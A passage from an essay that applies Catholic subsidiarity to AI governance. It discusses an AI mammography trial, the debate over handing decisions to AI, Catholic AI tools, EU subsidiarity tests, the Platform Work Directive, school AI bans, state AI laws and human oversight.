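The trial's main measure, however, was the rate of cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, after screening had failed to find them. There were 1.55 of these per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers showed, as they had set out to, that AI support was at most 20 per cent worse. They did not show that it reduced these cancers, so the benefit to the women is probable but not established.

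The researchers also tested AI as an aid to radiologists, not as a replacement, and at least one radiologist read every examination. The AI did decide by itself whether one or two radiologists read a woman's images, but that is a small decision compared with telling her she has no cancer. The results are therefore strong evidence against refusing such help on principle, though no pope has asked hospitals to refuse it. They provide little evidence about whether a hospital could dismiss its radiologists, because no group of women had their images read by AI alone.

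The argument from accuracy suits cancer screening because a woman either has a tumour or does not, and doctors can usually confirm which later. A court deciding whether to trust a prisoner who seems to have changed has no comparable fact to check its decision against. It can find out later whether he reoffended, but that does not settle whether he deserved the chance, so accurate prediction is only part of the court's task.

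### The dispute of November 2026

Mills's article, published on 25 November, started a public dispute about how far the argument extends. Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. He linked this view to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had told the New York Times in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", once society had had time to adapt. Amodei had also told CBS that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deployed them first. But Mills also reported Amodei's view that people will often want "to stay in charge", even if that means some worse decisions.

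Rivals had already begun to object, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, cited Genesis to argue that God gave humanity, not robots, dominion over the earth.

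Amodei answered the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and argued that no gain in efficiency or security was worth the loss of "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-government. In his view, the reporting had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. His view was mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, but Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that giving AI more agency is "clearly desirable in many cases and will save a lot of lives". He accepted that companies might need to slow or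 stop some uses, such as automation that threatens severe job losses or AI that helps to build its own successors without adequate supervision.

Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. The quotation does not show what he meant by "life-critical" cases. His remarks are compatible with his denial if he meant tasks such as steering a car, but harder to reconcile with it if he meant every decision on which a life depends.

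Amodei's stated position on government is close to the Catholic one, and Finnis, like him, thinks self-direction is worth some loss of efficiency. They disagree about decisions that put lives at risk. Amodei thinks the danger is a reason to let the machine decide, because mistakes there do the most harm, while Leo XIV thinks it is a reason to keep a person in charge, because nobody can undo the result. The two positions are compatible when a car brakes for a child, since the car is carrying out a decision people made long ago that cars should stop for children, much as an automatic defibrillator does for cardiac arrest. They conflict over autonomous weapons, because Leo XIV's ban on delegating lethal decisions makes no exception for a democracy whose enemies already have such weapons.

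The distinction between governing and completing a task is also unclear. Deciding whether Mrs Berg qualifies for housing benefit looks like a task, but deciding every housing claim, tax bill and school place in the country is most of what a government does for its people. A parliament could keep passing laws while machines decided every case under them. Amodei would presumably object at some point as machines took over more of these decisions, since he wants AI to stay subject to democratic processes, but the distinction between society and tasks does not establish where that point is.

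### AI as help for small bodies

Some Catholics think the best use of AI would strengthen smaller bodies instead of taking decisions away from them. The most prominent is Matthew Harvey Sanders, the founder of Longbeard, which builds AI tools for the Church. In an Advent lecture in London in December 2025, he defined subsidiarity as leaving matters to "the smallest, lowest, or least centralized competent authority" and said, "We need to apply subsidiarity to Artificial Intelligence." He argued that if three or four corporations own all the models, everyone else will be "digital serfs" who supply the data, buy it back as a service and accept the owners' morals with it.

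Sanders's main product, Magisterium AI, answers questions using, and citing, a collection that then held more than 29,000 Church and theological documents. A village priest preparing a homily can consult texts he would once have had to find in a seminary library. Longbeard also lets dioceses, schools and Catholic businesses build their own tools on its technology. Sanders compares this to running a shipyard, and imagines one app for canon lawyers and another to help pupils learn Latin.

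His more ambitious plan is Ephrem, a small language model that would run on a family's own computer and keep their calendar, emails and health records at home. If a question was too hard for Ephrem, it would remove the family's name and location, send the question to a large commercial model, and compare the reply with Catholic teaching before showing it to them. Sanders thinks a small model can manage this because training on well-chosen texts is more efficient than training on the whole internet. ThePrint reports that Ephrem is due to launch in 2027, so for now this description shows only what its builder hopes it will do.

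Walter Scheirer, in the National Catholic Reporter, thinks subsidiarity in business would require alternatives to Silicon Valley's products, and he mentions open-source projects alongside Longbeard. In *An Artificial Intelligence Ethics Guide for Catholic Charities* (2026), written for local agencies that serve the poor, Catholic Charities USA sees possible benefits in more ordinary uses, including translation, case management, client intake and disaster relief. With machine translation, for instance, an agency with four staff and no Tigrinya speaker could interview an Eritrean family on the day it arrives instead of sending it to an office in the state capital.

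Medicine may offer the strongest case. A clinic with one radiologist cannot give every woman the double reading that was standard in the Swedish trial. If software picked out the mammograms that needed a second opinion, the clinic might send only those to the city hospital and read the rest itself. Gommers and colleagues did not study small clinics, but they found that AI support reduced radiologists' reading work. Such software would help the clinic in Pius XI's sense, because it would let a smaller body do something it could not do before.

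Such help can still create a new dependence. In an interview with Crux, a Catholic news site that Longbeard has sponsored for years, Sanders said, "Whoever owns a system decides what it will and won't say" (Shiner (2026), in *Catholic AI leader likes new tech's chances to serve evangelization*). He meant that the Church should not rely on systems it does not control. But a parish does not control Longbeard either, and a family using Ephrem would read the world through a filter that a company had designed. The family would be better placed than the customer of a distant platform, because the model would run on its own machine and its records would stay at home, but it would still have no say in what the filter flagged. Sanders proposes that the Vatican help create a benchmark of how faithfully AI models reflect Church teaching, which would let a parish check Longbeard's work without relying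 on the company's own claims.

New Polity's *Delete Magisterium AI*, a Catholic reply to the London lecture, objects to Magisterium AI itself. Its writer argues that teaching the faith means bearing witness to it, and that when a chatbot gives a correct answer, no person is vouching for it. He also thinks such tools are unnecessary where people already have what the tools substitute for. In his own community, most young people have no smartphone, and nobody misses online event pages because word of mouth and custom are enough to fill the parties. He adds that the man calling AI inevitable is selling it, and that the product ended the writer's free trial after about ten questions.

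The writer's point about word of mouth is a good argument against a parish that replaces its catechist with a chatbot, but not against the clinic, which has no second radiologist for the software to displace. Whether a tool helps an institution or absorbs its work therefore depends largely on what the institution could already do. Sanders (2026) seems to accept part of the criticism, warning in *Matthew Harvey Sanders on 'Magnifica Humanitas'* against the temptation to outsource "not just the task but the thinking".

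### Adequate or better

Suppose a small body can do a job adequately, but a machine from outside would do it better. The small body keeps the task under the sufficiency test but loses it to the machine under a comparative test, which assigns the task to whoever performs it better. People who defend delegation by citing accident statistics are applying a comparative test, whether or not they use the term.

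Paragraph 79 of *Quadragesimo Anno* supports the sufficiency test, because Pius XI never asks who would do the work best. If the test were comparative, a guild would lose its right to its own work as soon as a ministry became slightly more efficient, and his claim that taking the work is an injustice would make no sense. Sanders's definition also supports the sufficiency test, because a "competent" authority need not be the most competent one.

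The wider tradition is less clear-cut, since John Paul II's argument that neighbours understand needs best rests on a comparison. But he offered it as another reason to respect smaller bodies, not as a replacement for the 1931 rule.

European law uses both tests. Evans, in *The Principle of Subsidiarity in European Union Law*, describes the EU principle as an adaptation of the Catholic one to relations between the Union and its member states. Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union applies wherever the Union does not have exclusive power to act. It permits Union action only if two conditions hold together:

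1. The member states cannot "sufficiently" achieve the aim, whether centrally or at regional and local level.
2. The Union can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action".

The first condition tests whether member states can do a task adequately, and the second whether the Union would do it better. Because both must hold, it is harder to move a task upwards under Article 5(3) than under either test alone. The task stays with a member state that does it adequately, even if the Union would do it better. It also stays there if the state does it badly but the Union would do no better. The Union's advantage must come from scale or effects, as with pollution that crosses a border, so having more capable officials would not be enough. The European Parliament's *The principle of subsidiarity* describes the purpose as safeguarding the ability of member states to take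 decisions and act.

The first condition is easy to overlook. EUR-Lex's *Principle of subsidiarity*, an entry on the EU's official legal website, explains that the Union does not act unless its action is "more effective" than national, regional or local action. Someone who read only that sentence would think the test was purely comparative. *Legitimate objectives in the principle of subsidiarity under Art. 5(3) TEU*, a law article, proposes asking whether the aim is legitimate before applying the other two steps. That would be useful for AI as well. If an insurer or a ministry buys a system to pay out less, people should first ask whether that aim is legitimate, and a low error rate does not show that it is.

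### A town benefits office

An example, with all figures invented, shows how much the tests' results can differ. A town's benefits office decides claims for housing support and gets 8 in every 100 wrong. A company outside the town offers a system, trained on claims from several hundred towns, that gets 5 in every 100 wrong. The table also includes two variations. In one, the staff use the system as an aid and get 4 in every 100 wrong. In the other, the office gets 30 in every 100 wrong without the system.

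| Errors per 100 claims (invented) | Sufficiency test | Comparative test | Both conditions, as in Article 5(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office 8, system 5 | Office keeps the decisions, if 8 is adequate | System decides | Office keeps them, if 8 is adequate |
| Office with the system as an aid 4, system alone 5 | Office keeps them | Office keeps them | Office keeps them |
| Office 30, system 5 | Office has no claim to keep them unaided | System decides | System may decide |

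Article 5(3) applies to the Union and its members, not to towns and software companies, so the last column uses only its structure. The system would probably meet the requirement about scale, because learning from hundreds of towns has made it more accurate.

In the first case, if the office handles 10,000 claims a year, it makes 800 mistakes where the system would make 500. Under the sufficiency test the town keeps its self-direction, but 300 more people get the wrong answer. This is the best objection to the test, because the good that Finnis describes goes to those who make the decisions while the errors fall on those who apply. An amateur orchestra that plays adequately harms nobody by declining to let professionals take over, but a benefits office that declines to use a more accurate system harms applicants.

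Delegation would still harm some people, however, because the system may get claims wrong that the office would have gotten right. Suppose that of every 100 claims, the office gets 8 wrong and the system gets 5 wrong, and that 2 of these are the same claims. Switching to the system would then spare six people and wrong three others. Three fewer errors is an improvement, but the three people newly wronged deserve an explanation as much as the woman with the missed cancer does.

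The number of errors that last also matters. Claimants care most about this figure, and a supplier who advertises only the first-round error rate leaves it out. In a small town, a claimant can walk in with the missing payslip, so suppose the office corrects 5 of its 8 errors within a week, while the company, which answers letters from another city, corrects only 1 of its 5. The office would then have 3 lasting errors and the system 4, so the office would keep the work even on a comparative test.

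Using the system as an aid removes the conflict in the table because the staff then do better than the machine alone. It also fits Pius XI's demand for help better than leaving the office to struggle. Catholic Charities USA gives its agencies similar advice. It treats AI as a resource that can suggest courses of action, but follows Francis in leaving decisions to people. It also quotes the US bishops' warning to Congress that automated screening for public benefits can have "potentially devastating consequences". But the staff might not get their errors down to 4. If they overruled the system where it was right and still made 6 errors, the comparative test would again favour the machine alone, though the sufficiency test would not, since an office that was adequate with 8 errors is also adequate with 6.

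If the office gets 30 cases in 100 wrong, it has no good defence. That is 3,000 wrong answers a year, and some of the people affected will lose their homes before anyone corrects the mistake. Both tests now allow the work to move, but Pius XI's principle also affects how it moves. The county or the State should first offer what the office lacks, such as trained staff or the same system as an aid. If that fails and someone else has to take over, under John Paul II's rule for substitution the arrangement should end once the town can manage again. Returning the work would be almost impossible if the office had dismissed its staff and handed its records to the supplier. The separate papal demand that somebody answer for each refusal still applies, however accurate the system is.

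Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "adequate". Eight errors in a hundred may have been respectable when nobody could do better. In Sweden, two radiologists without AI found 73.8 per cent of cancers, and that was the standard of good screening. That rate is much harder to call adequate once a trial has shown that radiologists can find 80.5 per cent with AI. Yet if the standard rises with every improvement in the machine, the sufficiency test becomes the comparative test and no longer protects anyone.

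A reasonable middle course is to base the standard on what the people served are owed, and to make it stricter where errors are harder to repair. A missed cancer can kill, so a clinic should have to stay close to the best available result, which for now it can do by accepting help. A benefits office that corrects most of its mistakes within a week can fall somewhat further short of the best result and still keep making its own decisions. Pius XI gives no figure for either, and a company selling a decision system would be a poor choice to set one because it has a financial interest in the answer.

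## Who should govern AI: states, international bodies or local communities

If a company should not set the standard for a decision system it sells, someone else has to, whether national governments, international bodies, or the schools, unions and towns that use the system. Supporters of each option cite subsidiarity, and they often quote the same paragraphs of *Magnifica Humanitas*.

### Subsidiarity as a restraint on the State

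People who favour limited government like paragraphs 68 and 69 of the encyclical, where Leo XIV recalls the Church's old insistence that the State must not absorb the individual or the family. The Libertarian Catholic, a website, counts them among the encyclical's most libertarian moments. Mises Wire's *Magnifica Humanitas, AI, and the State* takes the argument furthest, holding that markets disperse power and States concentrate it. It objects that the Pope warns against mass data collection without naming States as possible collectors. It also argues that regulators are as fallible and corruptible as anyone else, so giving them authority over technology only moves the concentration of power, and makes it worse because the State can make it permanent and enforce it. The article argues instead that thousands of people and firms should shape AI, and concludes that nobody, legislators included,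 "should ever write the rules for everyone else".

State licensing of chatbots carries a serious risk, because a government could refuse a licence to a dissident newspaper or an unpopular church and use the police to enforce the refusal. Regulation can also favour the large companies it targets. A large company can easily afford an outside audit of every homework program, but the same requirement could put a firm with six employees out of business.

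The writer is less convincing about where monopolies come from, blaming central banks for steering capital to large companies and keeping competitors out without offering evidence that this explains concentration in AI. ITIF, the Washington think tank, points to economies of scale and research costs, which would exist without a central bank.

ITIF is more moderate than Mises Wire. It accepts markets "governed by law" and some national regulation, but objects to heavy-handed or premature rules. It argues that private arrangements usually fit subsidiarity better than regulation does, and that authority should move upwards only when there is clear evidence that individuals, markets and local institutions cannot cope. It adds that *Rerum Novarum* came after more than a century of industrial development, while Leo XIV is writing before anyone can know how AI will turn out.

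The demand for evidence fits Finnis's reading of subsidiarity as a strong presumption. But the comparison with 1891 is an odd one to recommend, because by then several generations of workers had already lived with the conditions Leo XIII condemned.

ITIF also handles two older encyclicals badly. It quotes John Paul II's *Centesimus Annus* on the State's task of creating "favourable conditions" for economic activity. He calls this the State's indirect contribution, under subsidiarity, but in the next sentence he adds a direct one, under solidarity, which includes defending the weakest and limiting the freedom of those who set working conditions. ITIF then says Pius XI praised models in which firms enjoy "a certain monopoly privilege". The phrase comes from his description of Mussolini's syndicates, and it refers to their sole right to represent the workers or employers of a trade, not to one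 company's control of a market.

Not everyone who favours free markets draws these conclusions from the encyclical. In *Freedom and Responsibility* (2026), John Pinheiro, director of research at the Acton Institute, emphasises personal virtue and the Pope's view that nobody is at the mercy of unstoppable technological progress, and he does not argue against regulation. He reports without objecting that Leo XIV extends the "universal destination of goods", the teaching that the earth's goods are meant for everyone, to algorithms, platforms and data. He also quotes paragraph 73, which warns that subsidiarity without solidarity becomes "merely the protection of particular interests". That warning is hard to reconcile with the view in Mises Wire that subsidiarity is the whole answer to concentrated power.

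### Public authority above the companies

Other readers start from the Pope's claim in paragraph 5 that the largest technology companies have more resources than many governments. If so, a family or a town cannot make such a company do anything, so leaving AI to small bodies would leave it to the company. These readers can cite paragraphs 69 and 72, where Leo XIV expects States and transnational institutions to act. He also writes that people can no longer rely solely on the market's "invisible hand".

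Mathias Risse of Harvard University reaches a similar view without the Catholic premises. He had already named "technological power without governance" as one of three basic failures in the regulation of AI, and he thinks the Pope has found the same failure. The Pope objects to this power on grounds of subsidiarity, while Risse appeals to accountability and human rights. Their agreement makes the diagnosis more credible, but it also suggests that people can reach it without subsidiarity.

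Subsidiarity adds a rule for the level at which authority should sit and what it may do there. John XXIII worked out this rule in *Pacem in Terris* (1963), six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that public authority exists to promote the common good, so it must be able to do this. Some problems had become worldwide, and heads of government could not solve them through meetings and treaties, however sincere they were, because none had enough authority over the others. He concluded that the moral order itself requires a public authority with worldwide reach.

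In paragraph 140 he applies subsidiarity to this new authority, which must treat States as a State should treat families and intermediate bodies. It may deal only with problems so grave, vast and urgent that individual governments have little hope of solving them. In paragraph 141 he says it may not limit what States do or take over their functions. Its purpose is to create conditions in which governments, citizens and intermediate groups can do their own work more safely. All nations must consent to it, because people would fear that an authority imposed by the powerful served only a few.

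The case for a world authority in *Pacem in terris* extends Pius XI's opening concession, that some things now need large associations, to the world level. *Juan XXIII y la encíclica Pacem in terris* (Guitián, 2014) treats the encyclical as a good example of why the principles of Catholic social teaching cannot be separated. The common good justifies a world authority, and subsidiarity limits it.

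In paragraph 67 of *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict XVI repeated the call for "a true world political authority" that would be bound by law, recognised everywhere and able to make States comply. Its tasks would include disarmament, food security, the environment and migration. But in paragraph 57 he wanted the governance of globalisation to have several layers so that it would not become "a dangerous universal power of a tyrannical nature".

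The proposal divided Catholics. Commonweal's *In Defense of Politics* welcomed the "rude surprise" it held for champions of subsidiarity who despise the United Nations, and summed up the argument as the State being too big for some functions and too small for others. Williams, in *Global Governance and the Universal Common Good*, describes a predictable outcry from people who thought the idea utopian at best and pointed to half a century of experience with the UN. ITIF likewise finds it "curious" that Leo XIV wants international rules for AI, given what he says about leaving things to smaller bodies.

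It is less curious given paragraph 140 of *Pacem in Terris*, since the smaller body never had the power to solve a problem that no State can handle alone. The critics have a better case when they doubt that such an authority could exist. John XXIII makes it depend on the consent of all nations, and at Shenzhen Donald Trump opposed even global rules for AI. For now, this reading supports national laws, regional ones such as the EU's, and treaties on particular dangers. Leo XIV called in October for international institutions, but governments do not seem willing to go that far at present.

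### Families, schools and towns that choose for themselves

Andrew Mercer, in Front Porch Republic, writes that local people should always deal with local problems "if possible". Applied to AI, this means that a school, a union or a town decides whether to use a system and, if so, sets it up for its own purposes. Walter Scheirer's definition of subsidiarity in the National Catholic Reporter, which gives decisions to the people they most affect, supports much the same conclusion.

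Openly released models make this feasible. The developer publishes the model itself, and anyone with a good enough computer can download, run and adapt it. Suppose the school in the earlier examples replaced its rented reading tutor with one built on an open model. The company could no longer change the program in the middle of term, raise the price or see the pupils' records. A teacher who thought the tutor emphasized speed too much could ask a technician to adjust it.

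The school would not be fully independent, because the model's values would still come from whoever trained it and chose its training data, although the school could do more about those values. The school would also have to maintain the system, and might have nobody to complain to when the tutor went wrong. A federation of schools or a diocese could take on much of this work, as higher associations are meant to do.

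Open release also has a difficulty that supporters of local control tend to overlook, which is that developers cannot recall a model after publishing it. If the model turns out to be good at helping criminals break into hospital computers, the harm falls on towns that never chose to use it. Someone with wider responsibility than a school therefore has to judge which models are safe to publish, so local control of AI depends partly on a decision that no local body can make.

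### Companies or governments

Much of the disagreement is about whether companies or governments are the greater threat to small bodies. The Martens Centre observes that political power is "at least formally visible". A parent can read a law, find out who voted for it and vote against them, but can do none of this with a ranking algorithm. Mises Wire, by contrast, argues that companies lack the State's power to coerce.

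Both are right, and which point matters more depends on the case. A parish in a country that censors religious teaching should worry about the ministry, and an open model from a foreign company may protect it. A courier in a democracy who gets all his work through one app has more to fear from the company that runs the app. Paragraph 71's claim that technology companies are now the highest level fits the courier much better than the parish.

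The two dangers can also combine. ITIF takes the encyclical to suggest that large firms may capture the governments that regulate them, and Pius XI described financiers doing this in 1931. New powers for a ministry would then serve the firms. This seems to be the best argument for limited government, and moving regulation to an international body does not answer it, since companies can lobby there too. A better answer is to divide the new powers among several bodies, because companies would find it harder to capture the courts, the unions, the data-protection office and the parents' associations together.

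### Harms that cross borders, and the skill to decide

John XXIII would move a problem above the State only when individual governments cannot handle it. An AI-assisted attack launched from one country can shut down a hospital in another, so no State can fully protect its own hospitals. When an AI system marks an essay unfairly, the harm is confined to the classroom. Many cases are harder to place because the harm is local but the company responsible is based elsewhere. If a system run from Barcelona suspends a courier in Turin, the city of Turin cannot inspect that system.

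Governments may also fear that protecting workers will drive the work abroad. That fear is reasonable for translation, which people can do from anywhere, but not for delivering pizzas in Turin. The case for common international rules is therefore stronger for AI-managed work that can move abroad.

The strongest objection to local control of AI is that communities often lack the skill to judge it. Few parents can tell whether an AI reading tutor treats the children of immigrants unfairly. Unfairness is a question of fact that experts can test, so a national agency could publish its tests and leave the school to choose among the tutors that pass. The school would still decide what counts as reading well, since that is a question about aims, on which experts have no special standing. Under Pius XI's principle, a lack of skill is first a reason to help the smaller body, and a reason to replace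 it only if help fails.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, whose text is on EUR-Lex, can test all these views. It covers companies that organise work through an app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that about 43 million people in the EU work this way, and that companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire workers, assign jobs, set pay and dismiss people. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of these were later cleared of wrongdoing. Workers who answer such surveys may not be typical, but many of these respondents had been deactivated by mistake.

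Several of the directive's rules resemble what Leo XIV asks for:

- Companies must tell workers which data and main parameters their systems use, how much weight each parameter has, and what can lead to a suspension.
- A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm.
- The worker must receive written reasons by the day such a decision takes effect, and can ask for a review, which the company must answer within two weeks.
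- At least every two years the company must evaluate the effects of its automated decisions, with workers' representatives taking part. The staff who oversee the systems must have the authority to override them, and the company may not punish them for using it.

The directive also tries to restore app workers' ability to organise. They have no common workplace where they could meet, so companies must give them a way to contact each other and their representatives privately, and may not monitor these communications. Companies may not use automated systems to predict whether someone will join a union or go on strike. They must consult workers' representatives before they introduce an automated system or change it substantially. If the representatives need an expert to understand the system, a company with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for one, as long as the cost is proportionate.

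Pius XI would have recognised the problem, since an app leaves each courier to face the company alone. Here a very large public body uses its power to help a small association form and understand what it is dealing with, without deciding for it. Paying for an expert is a particularly good example of *subsidium*, because it treats the couriers' lack of technical skill as something to remedy.

In paragraph 109 of the encyclical, Leo XIV wants communities to make choices and corrections, but the rules on consultation only oblige a company to inform the representatives and hear them, after which it can go ahead. Couriers who are really self-employed keep the right to a human decision about their accounts, but only employees have the rights to information and consultation as workers. The directive's presumption of employment is therefore important. Where the facts show that a company directs and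 controls someone's work, the law presumes that he is an employee unless the company proves otherwise.

The directive justifies EU action in a single recital, which states that Member States cannot sufficiently achieve its aims and that the Union can achieve them better because of "the need to establish common minimum requirements". The recital repeats the two conditions of Article 5(3) but offers little argument that they are met. Some countries have achieved a good deal without the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli mention a 2020 ruling by a Bologna court against Deliveroo's system, which cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike. The same year, Spain's Supreme Court held that Glovo's couriers were employees. In August 2026, the Dutch authorities fined Uber 825 million euros for dismissing drivers automatically.

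But according to the same paper, workers should not have to win their rights one lawsuit at a time, and one country's judgment does not protect a courier in the next. The Union's directive sets only minimum rules. Governments may protect workers better than it requires, but may not use it as a reason to protect them less. They can entrust its implementation to employers' organisations and unions if both ask for this and the State makes sure that it works. This answers much of the fear that a higher authority will absorb the smaller ones. Governments must also avoid burdens that would hold back small businesses, though they have to work out for themselves how to do so.

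EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to carry out the directive on gig workers' status. On that day the European Commission urged them to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Stawiska's *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (2026) reports that the other 23 missed it, and adds that unions fear some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, which Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) lists among its subjects.

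The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC 2026) accused platforms in March of trying "to dilute, delay or distort" the directive. It has an obvious interest, but it prefers social dialogue, meaning negotiation between unions and employers, which is closer to Pius XI's hopes than to government control.

Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that on 25 September the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's regional governments, asked the federal government for a bill to transpose the directive. Saarland, Lower Saxony and Bremen had proposed the request. No draft had appeared. The regional governments wanted the national government to act, which is hard to explain if subsidiarity is a rule for keeping power at lower levels.

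### The school bans in New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced moratoriums on students' use of AI. In New York, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and the schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for students through eighth grade, when pupils are about 13. It covers nearly 600,000 children, according to News 12's *New York City schools ban student use of generative AI* (2026). Education Week reported that the Los Angeles moratorium applies to all the district's students.

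Gould (2026), in *NYC public schools to ban AI for teaching students below 9th grade*, describes a presentation that four people shared with her before the announcement. High schools may make limited use of AI, for topics such as AI literacy and preparing for work. Pupils with disabilities and those learning English keep their assistive technology. Teachers may not use AI for grading or for managing crises.

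Supporters of local control might welcome the two cities' decisions to decline products from some of the richest companies in the world. But a city, though small compared with those companies, is very large compared with a school. The New York system has roughly 900,000 pupils, and a principal whose teachers had been using an AI tutor well lost it along with everyone else. On the sufficiency reading of Pius XI, the city needs to justify making this decision for its schools, because many schools can choose their own teaching materials.

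The moratorium's best defence is that few schools can yet evaluate AI tutors themselves. A principal has no means of testing a tutor that changes every few months, and hears about it mainly from the people selling it. The moratorium lasts only a year, which fits John Paul II's rule that a higher body should withdraw as soon as it can. Whether it was right depends largely on how the city uses that year. The city will have helped schools if it tests the products, publishes its findings and lets schools choose, but it will have taken over their decision if it simply renews the ban every September.

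Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) notes that days before classes began, it was still unclear which tools New York City's ban affected. The city has far more staff than any school, but teachers know what is on their classroom computers and might have spotted the problem if asked.

The argument for the rule on grading is that pupils are owed a mark from someone who can answer for it. This falls under the papal demand for responsibility rather than under subsidiarity. Subsidiarity gives some protection to a teacher who lets a program mark essays, since she may be using her own judgement about how best to spend her time.

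### Federal limits on state AI laws

Americans disagree over whether the federal government should stop states from making their own AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing most such laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. That December President Trump signed an executive order setting up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Supporters of restricting state laws say that fifty sets of rules would burden companies, especially small ones, and help China. Opponents reply that Congress had offered little or nothing to replace the laws it would have blocked.

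Politicians have argued mainly about states' rights, competition and child safety, and less about subsidiarity. The market-minded replies to the encyclical from Mises Wire, ITIF and Pinheiro all discuss subsidiarity, but none mentions the state laws. Those laws are an awkward case for anyone who reads the principle as a limit on government, because blocking them would reduce regulation but would also mean a higher government taking a function from lower ones. ITIF's warning to the United Nations against concentrating authority at higher levels applies just as well to Congress.

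Subsidiarity does not forbid a national AI law. A company sells the same chatbot in Ohio and in Oregon, and a common rule may well protect people better than fifty different ones. The European directive, for example, sets a common minimum that each government may exceed. A ten-year ban on enforcing state laws, with no federal protection in their place, does nearly the opposite. It stops states from doing work they can do at least in part, without having the federal government do it instead. None of Pius XI's reasons for moving a task to a higher authority would justify this.

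This argument gives the states only limited support. California has almost 40 million people, and a state law can take over a school's decisions as completely as a federal one. Winning the dispute would give California more power without necessarily giving any to its families, schools and unions.

### Whether a principle that everyone claims decides anything

Mises Wire cites subsidiarity to reject regulation, Leo XIV cites it to ask for regulation, and New York could cite it both for and against its ban. A critic may reasonably suspect that people choose their conclusion on other grounds and add the principle afterwards. John XXIII partly admits the problem in *Pacem in Terris*, where he says it is difficult to determine in what form and to what degree a doctrine should apply to a given society (paragraphs 154 and 155) and leaves some of the hardest practical judgements to prudence (paragraph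 160).

Opposing sides can both appeal to subsidiarity without making the principle empty, just as two men in a fight can both claim self-defence and a court has to find out who struck first. Much of the disagreement about AI is likewise about the facts. People who think companies can capture any regulator will want fewer regulators, and people who have watched an app cut off a courier without explanation will want more, even if they agree completely about subsidiarity.

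Subsidiarity also excludes several positions. The view that nobody should write rules for everyone else cannot be a Catholic one, since Pius XI gives the State the tasks of directing, watching, urging and restraining. That view may be right for other reasons, but it leaves out the help that the principle requires. A world agency that approved every program a school wished to use would violate paragraph 141 of *Pacem in Terris*, however expert its staff. A company could not satisfy the principle by setting up a workers' council and choosing its members, because it would still be absorbing the smaller body. A government that left a village school to judge an AI tutor without help could not claim to be respecting the school's freedom.

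In the many cases that remain, subsidiarity mainly determines who has the burden of proof. Anyone who wants to move a decision to a higher level must show that the smaller body cannot make it adequately, even with help. ITIF accepts a similar rule for governments. If Leo XIV is right that companies can also be a higher level, a company that wants to decide what counts as good reading in ten thousand schools has the same burden of proof as a ministry would.

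## Whether human oversight works in practice

Nearly every plan for governing AI relies at some point on a person who checks the machine. The Platform Work Directive requires a human being to decide on suspensions, and Leo XIV requires human control over decisions to kill. Human oversight means that a person can understand, check, correct or stop what an automated system does. If people cannot do this in practice, a rule requiring it protects nobody and only determines in advance who will be blamed.

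The papal standard of control requires overseers to understand the system well enough to know when to doubt it, to have time to review its decisions and authority to reject them, and to be named so that others can hold them accountable afterwards. Meeting the first three requirements costs money, whereas an organisation can meet the fourth by adding a signature box to a form.

### Answering for a system nobody can explain

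Vatican texts acknowledge that people may not be able to understand the AI systems they are expected to oversee. Leo XIV writes in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* that the internal processes of AI systems remain unknown (para. 98). The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* says that these systems "sometimes follow paths that humans cannot reconstruct" (para. 45) and that no single individual can fully oversee the vast datasets they use (para. 53). Yet the note gives human decision-makers ultimate responsibility (para. 44), and the encyclical requires people to be able to reconstruct how a system used in war reached its decisions (para. 200).

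*Ethical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of the Catholic Church* (Trębski, 2025) divides the demand for "explicability" into intelligibility, which is about how a system works, and accountability, which is about who is responsible for the way it works. People can sometimes fairly be held accountable for a process without understanding much about how it works. Nobody fully understands how lithium treats bipolar disorder, but a psychiatrist who prescribes it can point to trials, monitor the patient's blood and stop the treatment, so she can answer for using the drug without knowing its mechanism.

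A hospital could answer for a program that reads scans in much the same way. The comparison works less well for a refused loan, because the applicant wants to know why the bank refused her. The program's good results on 50,000 other people give the bank a reason to use it, but they don't explain the decision in her case. Paragraph 164 of the encyclical requires credit decisions to be understandable, so a good test record would not be enough.

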